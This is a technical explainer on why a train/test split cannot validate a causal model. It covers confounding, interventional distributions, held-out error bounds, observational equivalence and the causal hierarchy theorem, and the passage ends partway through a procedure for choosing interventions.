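# Why a train/test split cannot validate a causal model, and what can be used instead

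## What do predictive models and causal models each claim?

A predictive model estimates something unknown about a case from what is already recorded about it, such as whether a patient will recover, given the patient's age and symptoms. A causal model estimates what will happen if someone acts, such as how many patients will recover if a hospital starts giving all of them a certain drug. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists build both kinds, often from the same records and sometimes with the same software. The standard check for a predictive model needs little more than data that were not used to build it. How to check a causal model is a problem that is "still largely unsolved", as Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023) write in *Quantitative probing*. A small example in which the two kinds of model give different answers helps show where the difficulty comes from.

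### One drug, two questions

Suppose a disease has a mild form and a severe form. The drug for it is hard on the body, so doctors give it mostly to patients with mild disease. These patients also recover more often than patients with severe disease, with or without the drug. A hospital has years of records showing how severe each patient's disease was on arrival, whether the patient took the drug, and whether the patient recovered.

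Anyone with the records can work out how often people who take a drug recover by counting the recoveries among them. But that count can't be used to work out how many people would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone, because the patients who took it were mostly mild cases and "everyone" includes the severe ones. Even if the drug did nothing, the people who took it would recover more often than the people who did not.

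Neal (2020), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, describes the difference as conditioning versus intervening. Conditioning on the drug means looking only at the people who happened to take it, while intervening means giving it to the whole population. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes observing as selecting cases from an existing distribution, and intervening as changing the process that produces the cases, which creates a new distribution.

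The observational distribution is the distribution of the data when nobody intervenes in the system. In the story, it consists of the shares of patients with each combination of severity, drug and recovery while doctors prescribe as usual. If x is the treatment and y is the outcome, p(y | x) is the probability of y among the people who had x, and it can be calculated from the observational distribution. The notation do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been. The interventional distribution, p(y | do(x)), is the distribution of the outcome after that intervention. When x is taking the drug and y is recovery, p(y | x) is the probability of recovery among people who take the drug, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of recovery if everyone is given it.

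The two differ in the story because severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome: it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Here it makes the drug look better than it is, but confounding can just as easily make a treatment look worse. In Neal's own example, doctors save the scarcer of two treatments for severe cases, and that treatment has the higher death rate overall even though its death rate is lower within both the mild and the severe group. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) describes the same pattern for kidney stones, where patients with large stones mostly got one treatment and patients with small stones mostly got the other.

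A causal question, such as what effect a drug has, also assumes that a patient who took the drug could have gone without it. A question about association doesn't need this assumption because, as Holland (1986) pointed out in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, it treats both variables simply as features of the people in the population.

### What an intervention changes

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The graph for the story has arrows from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. A graph can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. If income affected both who gets the drug and who recovers, this graph would be wrong, however well it fitted the hospital's records.

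Given such a graph, the observational distribution splits into one factor per variable, each giving the probability of that variable given its direct causes. With s for severity:

p(s, x, y) = p(s) · p(x | s) · p(y | x, s)

The factor p(s) is how common mild and severe disease are. The factor p(x | s) is how likely doctors are to give the drug to a patient of a given severity. The factor p(y | x, s) is how patients of a given severity fare with or without the drug.

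Now the hospital gives everyone the drug. The doctors' habits no longer matter, so p(x | s) drops out. The mix of mild and severe cases stays as it was, and so does the way each kind of patient responds:

p(s, y | do(x)) = p(s) · p(y | x, s)

Adding up over mild and severe cases gives the interventional distribution of recovery, and it is worth setting it beside the ordinary conditional one:

p(y | do(x)) = Σₛ p(s) · p(y | x, s)

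p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Both lines average the same recovery rates and differ only in how they weight them. The interventional line weights mild and severe disease by how common each is among all patients, while the conditional line uses how common each is among patients who took the drug, most of whom have mild disease. If treatment did not depend on severity, as a randomised trial ensures by design, p(s | x) would equal p(s) and both lines would give the same answer.

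Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the general version of this formula to a 1986 paper by Robins, who named it the g-formula. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) notes that it is also called "manipulated density" and "truncated factorization" because others later found it independently.

The step from the observational line to the interventional one assumes that changing how patients get the drug doesn't change the other factors. This assumption is called modularity or autonomy. It can fail, and Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change a patient's behaviour or how someone measures the outcome. In the story, patients who hear that the hospital now gives the drug to everybody might be quicker to report that they feel well. The old value of p(y | x, s) would then no longer apply, and it would have been almost impossible to predict this from records made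 before the change.

The formula also depends on the graph showing the correct order of events. Severity on arrival comes before the drug. If the hospital had instead recorded severity a week into treatment, the drug might already have changed it, and the same arithmetic on an identical table could give a wrong answer. This is why *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) argues that the effect of an intervention is contained in the causal model behind a distribution, not in the distribution alone.

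### Two outcomes per patient, one of them missing

A second way to set up the same problem uses potential outcomes instead of graphs. Each patient has two: Y(1), the outcome the patient would have with the drug, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The patient's own treatment effect is Y(1) minus Y(0). A patient who would recover either way has an effect of zero.

For a patient who took the drug, the hospital's record shows Y(1), and nobody will ever see Y(0). Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It applies even when someone flicks a light switch on and off and may seem to see both outcomes for the same room. Holland pointed out that this interpretation assumes nothing else changed in between, and that a light which had been flickering by itself would undermine that assumption.

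Average effects are easier to work with than individual effects. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) minus Y(0) over a population. In the story, it is the share of patients who would recover if everyone took the drug, minus the share who would recover if nobody did. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same average among individuals with the same recorded characteristics, such as patients with mild disease or patients with severe disease. A drug can have a modest ATE because it helps severe cases a lot and mild ones hardly at all. Neal shows that the distribution of Y(1) across the population is p(y | do(x)) with x set to "takes the drug", so the ATE is the same in either notation.

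Most later work follows Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, on when records can yield these averages. They noted that we cannot, in general, just compare people who took the drug with people who did not, because the records contain Y(1) only for those who took it and Y(0) only for those who did not, and the two groups may differ. Their central quantity is the propensity, the probability that an individual with given characteristics receives the treatment. In the story, it is high for mild cases and low for severe ones.

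They then required no unmeasured confounding and overlap. No unmeasured confounding means that the recorded characteristics are enough to remove all confounding. In the story, this means that among equally ill patients, who gets the drug is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. The assumption fails if doctors also withhold the drug from patients who look frail and never record the frailty. Overlap means that every kind of individual has some chance of getting each treatment. If doctors never gave the drug to severely ill patients, the records would contain no data on how such patients respond to it, and any estimate for them would be a guess based on the mild cases.

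If both requirements hold, we can calculate the ATE from the records. We find the difference in recovery between patients with and without the drug, separately for mild and severe disease, then average the two differences, weighted by the shares of mild and severe cases in the whole population. This is the same formula as the one from the graph. A lack of overlap tends to show up in the records, as a group with few or no patients on one of the treatments. Unmeasured confounding is harder to check because it concerns characteristics nobody recorded and outcomes nobody saw. The design of a properly run randomised trial guarantees both requirements, which is the main reason for running one.

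Two further assumptions are easy to overlook because they are built into the notation. "The drug" must mean the same treatment for every patient, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's recovery. Wang and colleagues give vaccines as an example where the second assumption fails, since a person's chance of catching a disease depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

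Some causal questions are about what would have happened to one person, given what actually happened, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. These differ from questions about which policy is better, and Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Someone calls heads and loses. Calling heads is as good a policy as calling tails, but calling tails on that flip would have won them $10,000. Answering questions about individual outcomes like this usually requires stronger assumptions, often untestable ones, and even a randomised trial does not generally settle them. The causal models discussed here answer only questions about policies.

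### What counts as a causal model

Causal models can also be written as structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) treats potential outcomes, graphs and structural equations as closely related languages, and notes that structural equations and potential outcomes are formally equivalent under some common assumptions. The three are not interchangeable for every purpose. For example, according to Wang and colleagues, the do notation cannot directly express the effect of the drug among the people who actually took it. The choice of language matters little for validation, and a broad definition is more useful.

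Grünbaum and colleagues define a causal model as anything that can be used to answer interventional questions, that is, anything that outputs p(y | do(x)) or an effect computed from it. A causal graph alone does not qualify, because the three arrows in the story do not determine how many patients recover. Someone has to add the probabilities, or data and a method for estimating them. A whole analysis can count as a single model, including the data cleaning, the algorithm that proposes a graph, and the regression that produces the final number. So can a pair of regressions, one predicting recovery with the drug and one without it, whose predictions an analyst averages over all patients, or a senior physician who gives a numerical estimate of the drug's effect.

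Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Causal modelling without introducing counterfactuals or abstract distributions*, interpret a causal model as predicting the average outcome in a specific group of people if all of them get treatment t. This interpretation doesn't require counterfactual outcomes. On this interpretation, a causal claim is an ordinary prediction about an unusual situation, and anyone can compare the prediction with the result if that situation arises.

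That comparison requires agreement on what would count as the situation. Suppose the hospital gives everyone the drug and recoveries fall short of the forecast. The modeller can reply that the hospital must have changed something else as well, so it did not really carry out do(x). In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) prove that this excuse is always available under one natural-seeming rule for which actions count as interventions. Under that rule, every model of the type they study that fits the observational distribution is automatically right about interventions too, and no experiment could refute it. The practical remedy is to name the action beforehand, such as "every patient gets this pill on admission", so that the model's prediction about it can turn out false.

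With the action fixed, a causal model takes in a proposed treatment and outputs a number, so from the outside it looks much like a predictive model. Analysts usually check a predictive model with a held-out test, in which they fit the model on one part of the data and measure its error on the rest. If future cases come from the same distribution as the data, that error is a fair estimate of the model's future error.

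The held-out test requires no knowledge of medicine or of a model's insides, and it works the same way for a two-line formula and a neural network. No test this general is available for causal models. However many records the hospital sets aside, every one will describe a patient whose doctor prescribed in the usual way. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (2023) makes the same complaint about algorithms that infer causal graphs from data, which lack "even the causal equivalent of a validation set". Substitutes exist, including the proposal by Grünbaum and colleagues to test a model on effects that experts already know, but each requires something extra, such as an experiment, an assumption or outside knowledge.

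## Why does a held-out test work for predictive models?

Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will recover, and an analyst fits a model on half of 20,000 old records. The analyst then runs the model on the other 10,000, and it gets 1,650 wrong, an error rate of 16.5%. The hospital can expect roughly the same error rate on next year's patients, provided they resemble the old ones and doctors prescribe as before.

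A loss is the penalty for one prediction. The error rate above uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For a number, such as days in hospital, analysts more often use the squared error. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a stated distribution. Let z stand for everything the model takes into account about a patient, including whether the patient took the drug, and let f(z) be the model's prediction. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define the risk under a distribution P in essentially this way:

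R_P(f) = E_P[ loss(f(z), y) ]

A model's risk is defined only for a given distribution P, and the same model can have a low risk under one distribution and a high risk under another.

### Why the average is on target

The analyst freezes the model before looking at the held-out cases. Call the losses on those cases L₁ to Lₙ. Each case comes from P, so each loss has expected value R_P(f). The expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations, a fact called linearity of expectation, so

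E[(L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n] = (E[L₁] + … + E[Lₙ]) / n = R_P(f)

The mean held-out loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk, meaning it can be too high or too low on any one test set but is right on average across test sets. This is true regardless of how f works internally.

This argument requires the test cases to be identically distributed, but it does not require the independence that is also part of "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), because linearity of expectation holds even for dependent quantities. In an extreme case, a clerk picks one patient at random and mistakenly copies that record 10,000 times. The mean loss is then either 0 or 1, which is useless to the hospital, but its average over all the patients the clerk might have picked still equals the risk.

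The argument requires the test cases to be independent of the model. If a patient had one visit in the training set and another in the test set, a model that had memorised the first visit would do better on the second than on a stranger's. The mean test loss would then underestimate the loss on new patients. Analysts avoid this by splitting the data by patient instead of by visit.

### How close one test set comes

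The hospital has only one test set, so it also needs to know how far off a single average is likely to be. For this it needs the test cases to be independent of each other. If they are, and every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large miss:

P( |mean loss − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Lecture slides from the Czech Technical University call this the probability of a "bad test set" and then solve the formula for ε at a chosen confidence level. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.05, so ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, ε is 0.0136, and the model's risk is between about 15.1% and 17.9%, with 95% confidence. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many cases.

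The proof uses independence in only one step, which is marked in Georgia Tech lecture slides. The proof takes the exponential of the summed losses, which is a product of one exponential per case. If the cases are independent, the expectation of this product equals the product of the expectations, which is not generally true otherwise.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative margin because it uses only the range of the losses. The usual normal approximation, which uses their variance, gives about ±0.7 percentage points here instead of ±1.4.

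Dependence between cases can widen these intervals a lot. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, use a formula for the variance of an average whose terms are correlated in blocks. If each block has m cases, the correlation within a block is ρ, and different blocks are uncorrelated, it reduces to

Var(mean loss) = (σ² / n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single loss. Say the 10,000 records are really ten visits each by 1,000 patients, and the model's losses on one patient's visits have correlation 0.5. The last factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the test set is only as informative as about 1,800 independent cases, and ±0.7 points becomes ±1.7. An analyst who prefers Hoeffding's guarantee can treat each patient's average loss as one observation, since the patients are independent of each other. That leaves n = 1,000 and an interval of ±4.3 points.

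A weak correlation shared by all cases can make the estimate of average loss less precise than a strong correlation within small blocks does. If every pair of losses had a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all the records come from one bad flu season, 10,000 cases would give an estimate about as precise as one from 99 independent cases. Collecting more records from that season would barely help, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

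### Does adding up errors require independence?

Grünbaum and colleagues assign the two halves of i.i.d. somewhat different jobs. They also trace the train/test split to identical distribution. But in the preprint of their article they argue that independence is what permits adding up errors case by case, and that without it squared and absolute error would "lose their theoretical backing". Their argument goes through the likelihood, the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the data. For independent cases, it factorises:

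p(data | θ) = p(z₁, y₁ | θ) · p(z₂, y₂ | θ) · … · p(zₙ, yₙ | θ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per case. To see how squared error comes out of this, let y be a patient's days in hospital, and suppose that y equals the model's prediction plus normally distributed noise with a fixed variance σ². Up to a constant that does not depend on θ, the log-likelihood is

−(1 / 2σ²) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_θ(zᵢ))²

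So the parameters that make the data most probable are the ones with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the same steps lead to absolute error. If the noise is correlated between patients, the log-likelihood also contains products of different patients' errors, so the sum of squares no longer matches it.

This explains one common reason for fitting models by least squares, but a held-out test does not depend on that reason. A hospital might care about squared error because large misjudgements of length of stay cause much more trouble with beds than small ones. The mean squared error on the test set estimates the expected squared error whether or not the noise is normal. The 0–1 loss counts mistakes, which doesn't require a likelihood either. If the cases are not independent, the average test loss is less precise and loses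 its likelihood interpretation, but it remains unbiased.

Grünbaum and colleagues make a smaller slip in the published article, where they write that the expected error on an unseen case equals the mean error on the test set. It equals the *expected value* of that mean. By the normal approximation above, the mean error on a single test set of 10,000 cases can easily be off by a few tenths of a percentage point.

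Their main conclusion still holds after both corrections, because it depends on identical distribution, and interventions change the distribution. The corrections do help locate the problem, since analysts can often make up for correlated records by collecting more of them, from other patients or other seasons, but more records of the same kind don't fix a changed distribution. Errors in predicted *effects* can't be averaged this way either, but that is because no record contains a patient's true effect.

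### Testing many models on the same data

The guarantee above covers one model, fixed before the test. An analyst who tries 1,000 models and reports the best score will usually report one that is too good, because the best score is partly due to luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans one colour at a time until they find a colour that correlates with acne.

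If the analyst fixed all 1,000 models before touching the test set, the interval widens only modestly, because its width depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The chance that at least one score is off by more than the margin is at most the sum of the individual chances, so allowing each model a thousandth of the 5% keeps the total within 5%. The interval becomes ±√(ln 40,000 / 2n), or ±2.3 points instead of ±1.4, and it holds for all the models at once, including the winner.

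Analysts usually look at a score, change the model and test again. The later models then depend on the test set, even if nobody sees the test cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly. To score k models accurately when each is chosen in light of earlier scores, the analyst may need a test set that grows in proportion to √k instead of log k.

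Automated systems that keep modifying themselves to score better can run into this quickly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. They used one fixed set of test cases to decide which changes to keep. Under some common selection rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements when checked on other data. This fell to zero when they told the language model only which change, if any, was accepted, and required stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grew.

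Human analysts seem to overfit held-out sets less than the theory would suggest. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants checked their models repeatedly against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Allouah and Duchi summarise the study as finding little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation, by Blum and Hardt, is that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, so they learn little about the quirks of the test set.

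Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection extends to tests with several criteria, where many more models can be the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with submissions designed to exploit the feedback. When the feedback showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the feedback showed only new record scores on a single overall measure, this happened in 49% of trials. How often ordinary development has the same effect, without a deliberate attack, is an open question.

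The simplest remedy is a second test set that nobody uses until the end. Netflix did this in its 2006 to 2009 contest to predict film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, used half of them for a running leaderboard and picked the winner with the other half.

### What cross-validation estimates

Setting aside half the data is wasteful when there are only a few hundred records. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The analyst then averages the ten scores and usually refits the model on all the data before using it.

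Luo and Barber distinguish how good a particular fitted model is from how good the *algorithm* is, meaning the average risk of the models it would produce from different training sets of the same size. A single held-out set lets the analyst estimate the first directly, as long as they then use the model they tested and don't refit it.

Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted the same way to different data sets more closely than it estimates the error of the one model the analyst has fitted. Bates and colleagues prove this for linear models fitted by least squares, under standard assumptions about the noise. In that setting, the analyst would learn just as much about the fitted model's error by cross-validating on a second data set with the same patients' characteristics but freshly drawn outcomes. The difference between the two errors matters most when the model has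 many parameters for the amount of data. It becomes negligible when the number of parameters is fixed and there is plenty of data.

The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation can also be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features each, and found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, so the errors are correlated, and the standard formula doesn't account for this correlation.

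Cross-validation can still be a better choice than a single split in small samples. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods as estimates of one specific model's error. When the test set was small, cross-validation was more accurate because its average is less noisy, even though it estimates a slightly different quantity. The single split was more accurate when the test set was large and the training set was small.

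### Which distribution the guarantee covers

Suppose a model f is chosen without using the test cases, and the n test cases are drawn independently from P. Then, with probability at least 95%, the model's mean 0–1 loss on the test cases is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of its risk R_P(f). This guarantee covers risk under P, the distribution the test cases come from, but not under any other distribution, however similar.

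Even small differences between the test data and new data can matter. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, reports that every model did worse on the new images and attributes this to a slight difference in distribution. The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. The ranking of the models barely changed, and Hardt reports similar stability across other image data sets in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Stable rankings are encouraging for people who only want to pick the best image classifier, but this stability is an observation about those models and data sets, and the derivation does not imply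 it.

*No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) points out that we infer a model's error from a held-out test rather than measure it. The inference requires assumptions about how the data were collected, but none about the model. The test can't check those assumptions without circular reasoning. If the held-out cases come from the wrong distribution, the score won't show it.

In the drug example, P is the observational distribution, in which doctors give the drug mostly to patients with mild disease. Suppose the 16.5% error rate breaks down as follows.

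| Patients | Share now | Share if everyone gets the drug | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| Mild, no drug | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Severe, drug | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Severe, no drug | 45% | 0% | 20% |

The model does worst on severely ill patients who take the drug, perhaps because the training data contained so few of them. They make up only 5% of the held-out records, so they hardly affect the score. If the hospital gives everyone the drug, severely ill patients who take it become half of all patients, and the overall error rate rises to 25% even if the error rate in each row stays the same. The interval of 15.1% to 17.9% was correct for the distribution the records came from. More held-out records would only narrow it around 16.5%.

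## Why can models with the same test score disagree about an intervention?

Suppose the hospital's records show only whether each patient took the drug and whether the patient recovered. Half the patients took it. Of these, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not. There are so many records that sampling error is negligible. Three analysts each build a causal model that fits these figures.

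Model A has no confounding. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.40 to 0.80, so its effect is +0.40.

Models B and C add a cause that is missing from the records. Half the patients have mild disease, and doctors give the drug to 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. In model B the drug does nothing. In model C it does a little harm to everyone. The chances of recovery are:

| | Mild, drug | Mild, no drug | Severe, drug | Severe, no drug |
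|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

In both models, 90% of the patients who take the drug are mild cases and 90% of those who don't are severe. Model B therefore implies these recovery rates:

with the drug: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

without it: 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.40

Model C implies the same ones:

with the drug: 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.80

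without it: 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.40

So under all three models, 40% of patients take the drug and recover, 10% take it and don't recover, 20% recover without it, and 30% neither take it nor recover. The models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same observational distribution.

If the hospital gives the drug to everyone, half the patients who take it will be mild cases, not 90%. The models then give different answers:

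| | Recovery if everyone takes it | Recovery if nobody does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.08 |

A held-out test can't separate them. Asked about a patient in the records, each model predicts a 0.80 chance of recovery if the patient took the drug and 0.40 if not. The expected squared error is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.20

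for all three. In fact, because the models make the same prediction for every record, they tie on every test set, of any size and with any loss.

Scoring the models' interventional predictions on the patient records can't show which model is right, because it favors the assumption that there is no confounding. Model C predicts 0.56 for each patient who took the drug and 0.64 for each patient who didn't, which gives an expected squared error of 0.258. The error is 0.24 for model B and 0.20 for model A. Model A would have the lowest error even if model C were true, because its predictions are the recovery rates in the records. Among predictions that depend only on whether a patient took the drug, those rates always have the lowest squared error on those records.

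The records do rule out some effects. If everyone took the drug, the 40% of patients who took it and recovered would still recover, and the 10% who took it and didn't recover still wouldn't. Nobody knows how the other 50% would do, so the overall recovery rate could be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. By the same reasoning, it would be between 0.20 and 0.70 if nobody took the drug. The effect is therefore between −0.30 and +0.70. More records of the same kind would make our estimates of the two ends of this range more precise, but they wouldn't bring the ends closer together.

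### What if the hospital records severity?

Suppose model C is true and the hospital starts to record severity. This rules out model B, because mild patients recover less often with the drug (86%) than without it (94%). If the hospital records severity before treatment, and severity is the only confounder, averaging over mild and severe cases gives the correct effect of −0.08.

But a very different process could produce the same records. Suppose all patients are equally ill on arrival, half of them take the drug for reasons unrelated to their health, and staff record severity a week later. By then the disease is mild in 90% of the patients who took the drug and in 10% of the others, because the drug works. The two processes split the same distribution in different ways:

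p(s) · p(x | s) · p(y | x, s) = p(x) · p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

This equation holds for any distribution, so models of the two processes fit the records equally well. Including severity lowers both models' expected squared error from 0.20 to about 0.168. Testing the independences that a graph implies can expose some wrong graphs, but it doesn't help here because neither graph implies any.

In the second process, the drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.40. Among patients with the same recorded severity, that probability is still 0.08 lower for those on the drug. But the drug also raises the share of mild cases from 10% to 90%, and the probability of recovery is 0.60 higher for mild cases than for severe ones. This adds 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, so the total effect is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40. An analyst who adjusted for severity would estimate the effect as −0.08 and wrongly conclude that the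 drug was slightly harmful.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case from early in the covid-19 pandemic. A model built from the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom gave current smokers a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than comparable non-smokers. Its developers warned against reading this causally, but policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding people at high risk.

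A likely explanation is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health hides the harm that smoking does through the lungs. It can also introduce bias, because a non-smoker with a respiratory disease is more likely to have another cause of it, such as a genetic one, and that cause may itself raise the risk of dying from covid-19.

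### How general is the problem?

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that examples like this one are typical. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three layers of questions: observational, interventional and counterfactual. The counterfactual layer includes questions about individual outcomes, such as whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it.

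Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural equation models with finitely many variables and no causal loops. For almost every such model, the answers to all the questions in one layer do not determine all the answers in the layer above. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one. Exceptions do exist. For example, if a coin flip determines X and Y copies X, experiments on the system determine all the counterfactuals too.

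The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For the step from observation to intervention, every model has another with exactly the same observational distribution and a different answer to at least one interventional question. More data would not solve this problem, because it remains even when the observational distribution is known perfectly.

The proof constructs the second model. If the variables in the original model depend on each other, the second model attributes all of that dependence to a single hidden cause, much as model B does. If they don't depend on each other, the second model contains an effect that leaves no trace in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common kinds of patient:

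- patients who take the drug and would recover either way
- patients who don't take it and would recover either way
- patients who take it and wouldn't recover either way
- patients who don't take it and don't recover, but would have recovered with it

Half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't, so the records show no association between the drug and recovery. Yet 50% of all patients would recover if nobody took the drug, and 75% would recover if everyone did.

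*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) argues that even a cleverer method cannot solve this problem if it uses only the observational distribution. Two observationally equivalent models give the method the same input, so when they disagree about an intervention, it would have to output two different numbers for that input to be right about both.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, many causal questions can be answered if we add assumptions to the data, such as a causal graph. The hospital can get −0.08 from its records if it knows that severity came first and that nothing else confounds the comparison. But it can't learn either fact from the distribution of severity, drug and recovery alone.

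### Can assumptions about the equations identify causes?

Some methods can infer the direction of causation from purely observational data without contradicting the theorem, because they add assumptions about noise or the form of the equations. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention a well-known case in which observational data determine the whole causal model if all relationships are linear, the noise is not normally distributed, and there are no hidden common causes.

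As a toy example, let X and the noise N be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N. If we predict Y from X, the error is N, which is independent of X.

The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2. This is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2, but always off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of the error depends on Y, so a linear model in which Y causes X, with independent noise, cannot produce these data. Under the assumptions, X must cause Y. If X and N were normally distributed instead, the errors would be independent in both directions, and either direction would fit the data equally well.

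In this example, the assumptions let the analyst infer the direction of causation and the size of the effect without an experiment. But the same data could arise if Y caused X, with noise that appears only when Y is 0. The analyst rejects this explanation because the assumptions don't allow the amount of noise to depend on the cause. A hidden common cause could also produce the same data, but the analyst has assumed there isn't one.

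Data can sometimes show that such assumptions are false. For example, if the errors depend on the predictor no matter which variable is used to predict the other, the assumptions can't all be true. But if an assumption decides between two observationally equivalent models, observational data can't confirm it, because the data would look the same if it were false. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, knowledge of the measuring instrument, or earlier experiments.

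Ibeling and Icard prove a related result for counterfactuals, the next layer up. Even with unlimited ideal experiments, we could not statistically verify any assumption that would let us work out arbitrary counterfactuals from observational and experimental data.

Assumptions about functional form would not help much with the drug, because the hospital already knows that patients take it before they recover, and so knows the direction of any effect. It does not know whether something else affected both. The assumption that favours model A is that the choice of patients had nothing to do with their health. This assumption would have strong support if the hospital had allocated the drug by lottery, but it has very little in ordinary records, where doctors choose who gets the drug.

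### How much can a few interventions settle?

Intervening is another way to choose between observationally equivalent models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) calculates how badly a method can do without interventions and proposes a procedure for choosing which interventions to make.

They start with all the candidate models that fit the observed data perfectly. A candidate's interventional risk, R, is the share of permitted interventions whose outcome it gets wrong. R(P, P′) is the share on which two candidates P and P′ differ. Their observational floor theorem is that, for any method that sees only observational data,

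(worst expected risk over the candidates that might be true) ≥ ½ · (largest R(P, P′) between two candidates)

The proof uses the two candidates that differ most. The method receives the same data whichever of them is true, so it behaves the same way in both cases. The distances from any model it outputs to the two candidates must add up to at least the distance between the candidates. So for at least one of them, the expected risk is at least half that distance.

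The same reasoning applies to the drug. Its effect is +0.40 under model A and −0.08 under model C, a difference of 0.48. Any estimate based only on the original records, without severity, is therefore off by at least 0.24 under at least one of the two models.

Unlike models A and C, the candidates in the theorem differ without a hidden confounder. They differ because some combinations of inputs never occurred in the data, so nothing constrains what a model predicts for them. If a combination is merely rare, the floor will drop when it eventually turns up, but if it occurs only when someone intervenes, collecting more data without intervening will not lower the floor.

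Khanzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten digits. Each image has a left digit, a right digit and a third digit that acts as a pointer. Digits of 5 and above count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large one selects the right, and the image's label is 1 if the selected digit is large. Each digit also has a colour between green and red. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every label right from the colours alone.

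Standard image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, recolouring it or swapping it with a digit of the other size. The classifiers disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. A rule that uses only colour disagrees equally often, so the classifiers had evidently learned that rule. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the training data included mismatches, and with enough images the error on edits fell to 3%.

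Their procedure for choosing interventions keeps a list of all candidates that still fit:

1. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two candidates on the list make different predictions.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Remove every candidate whose prediction was wrong.
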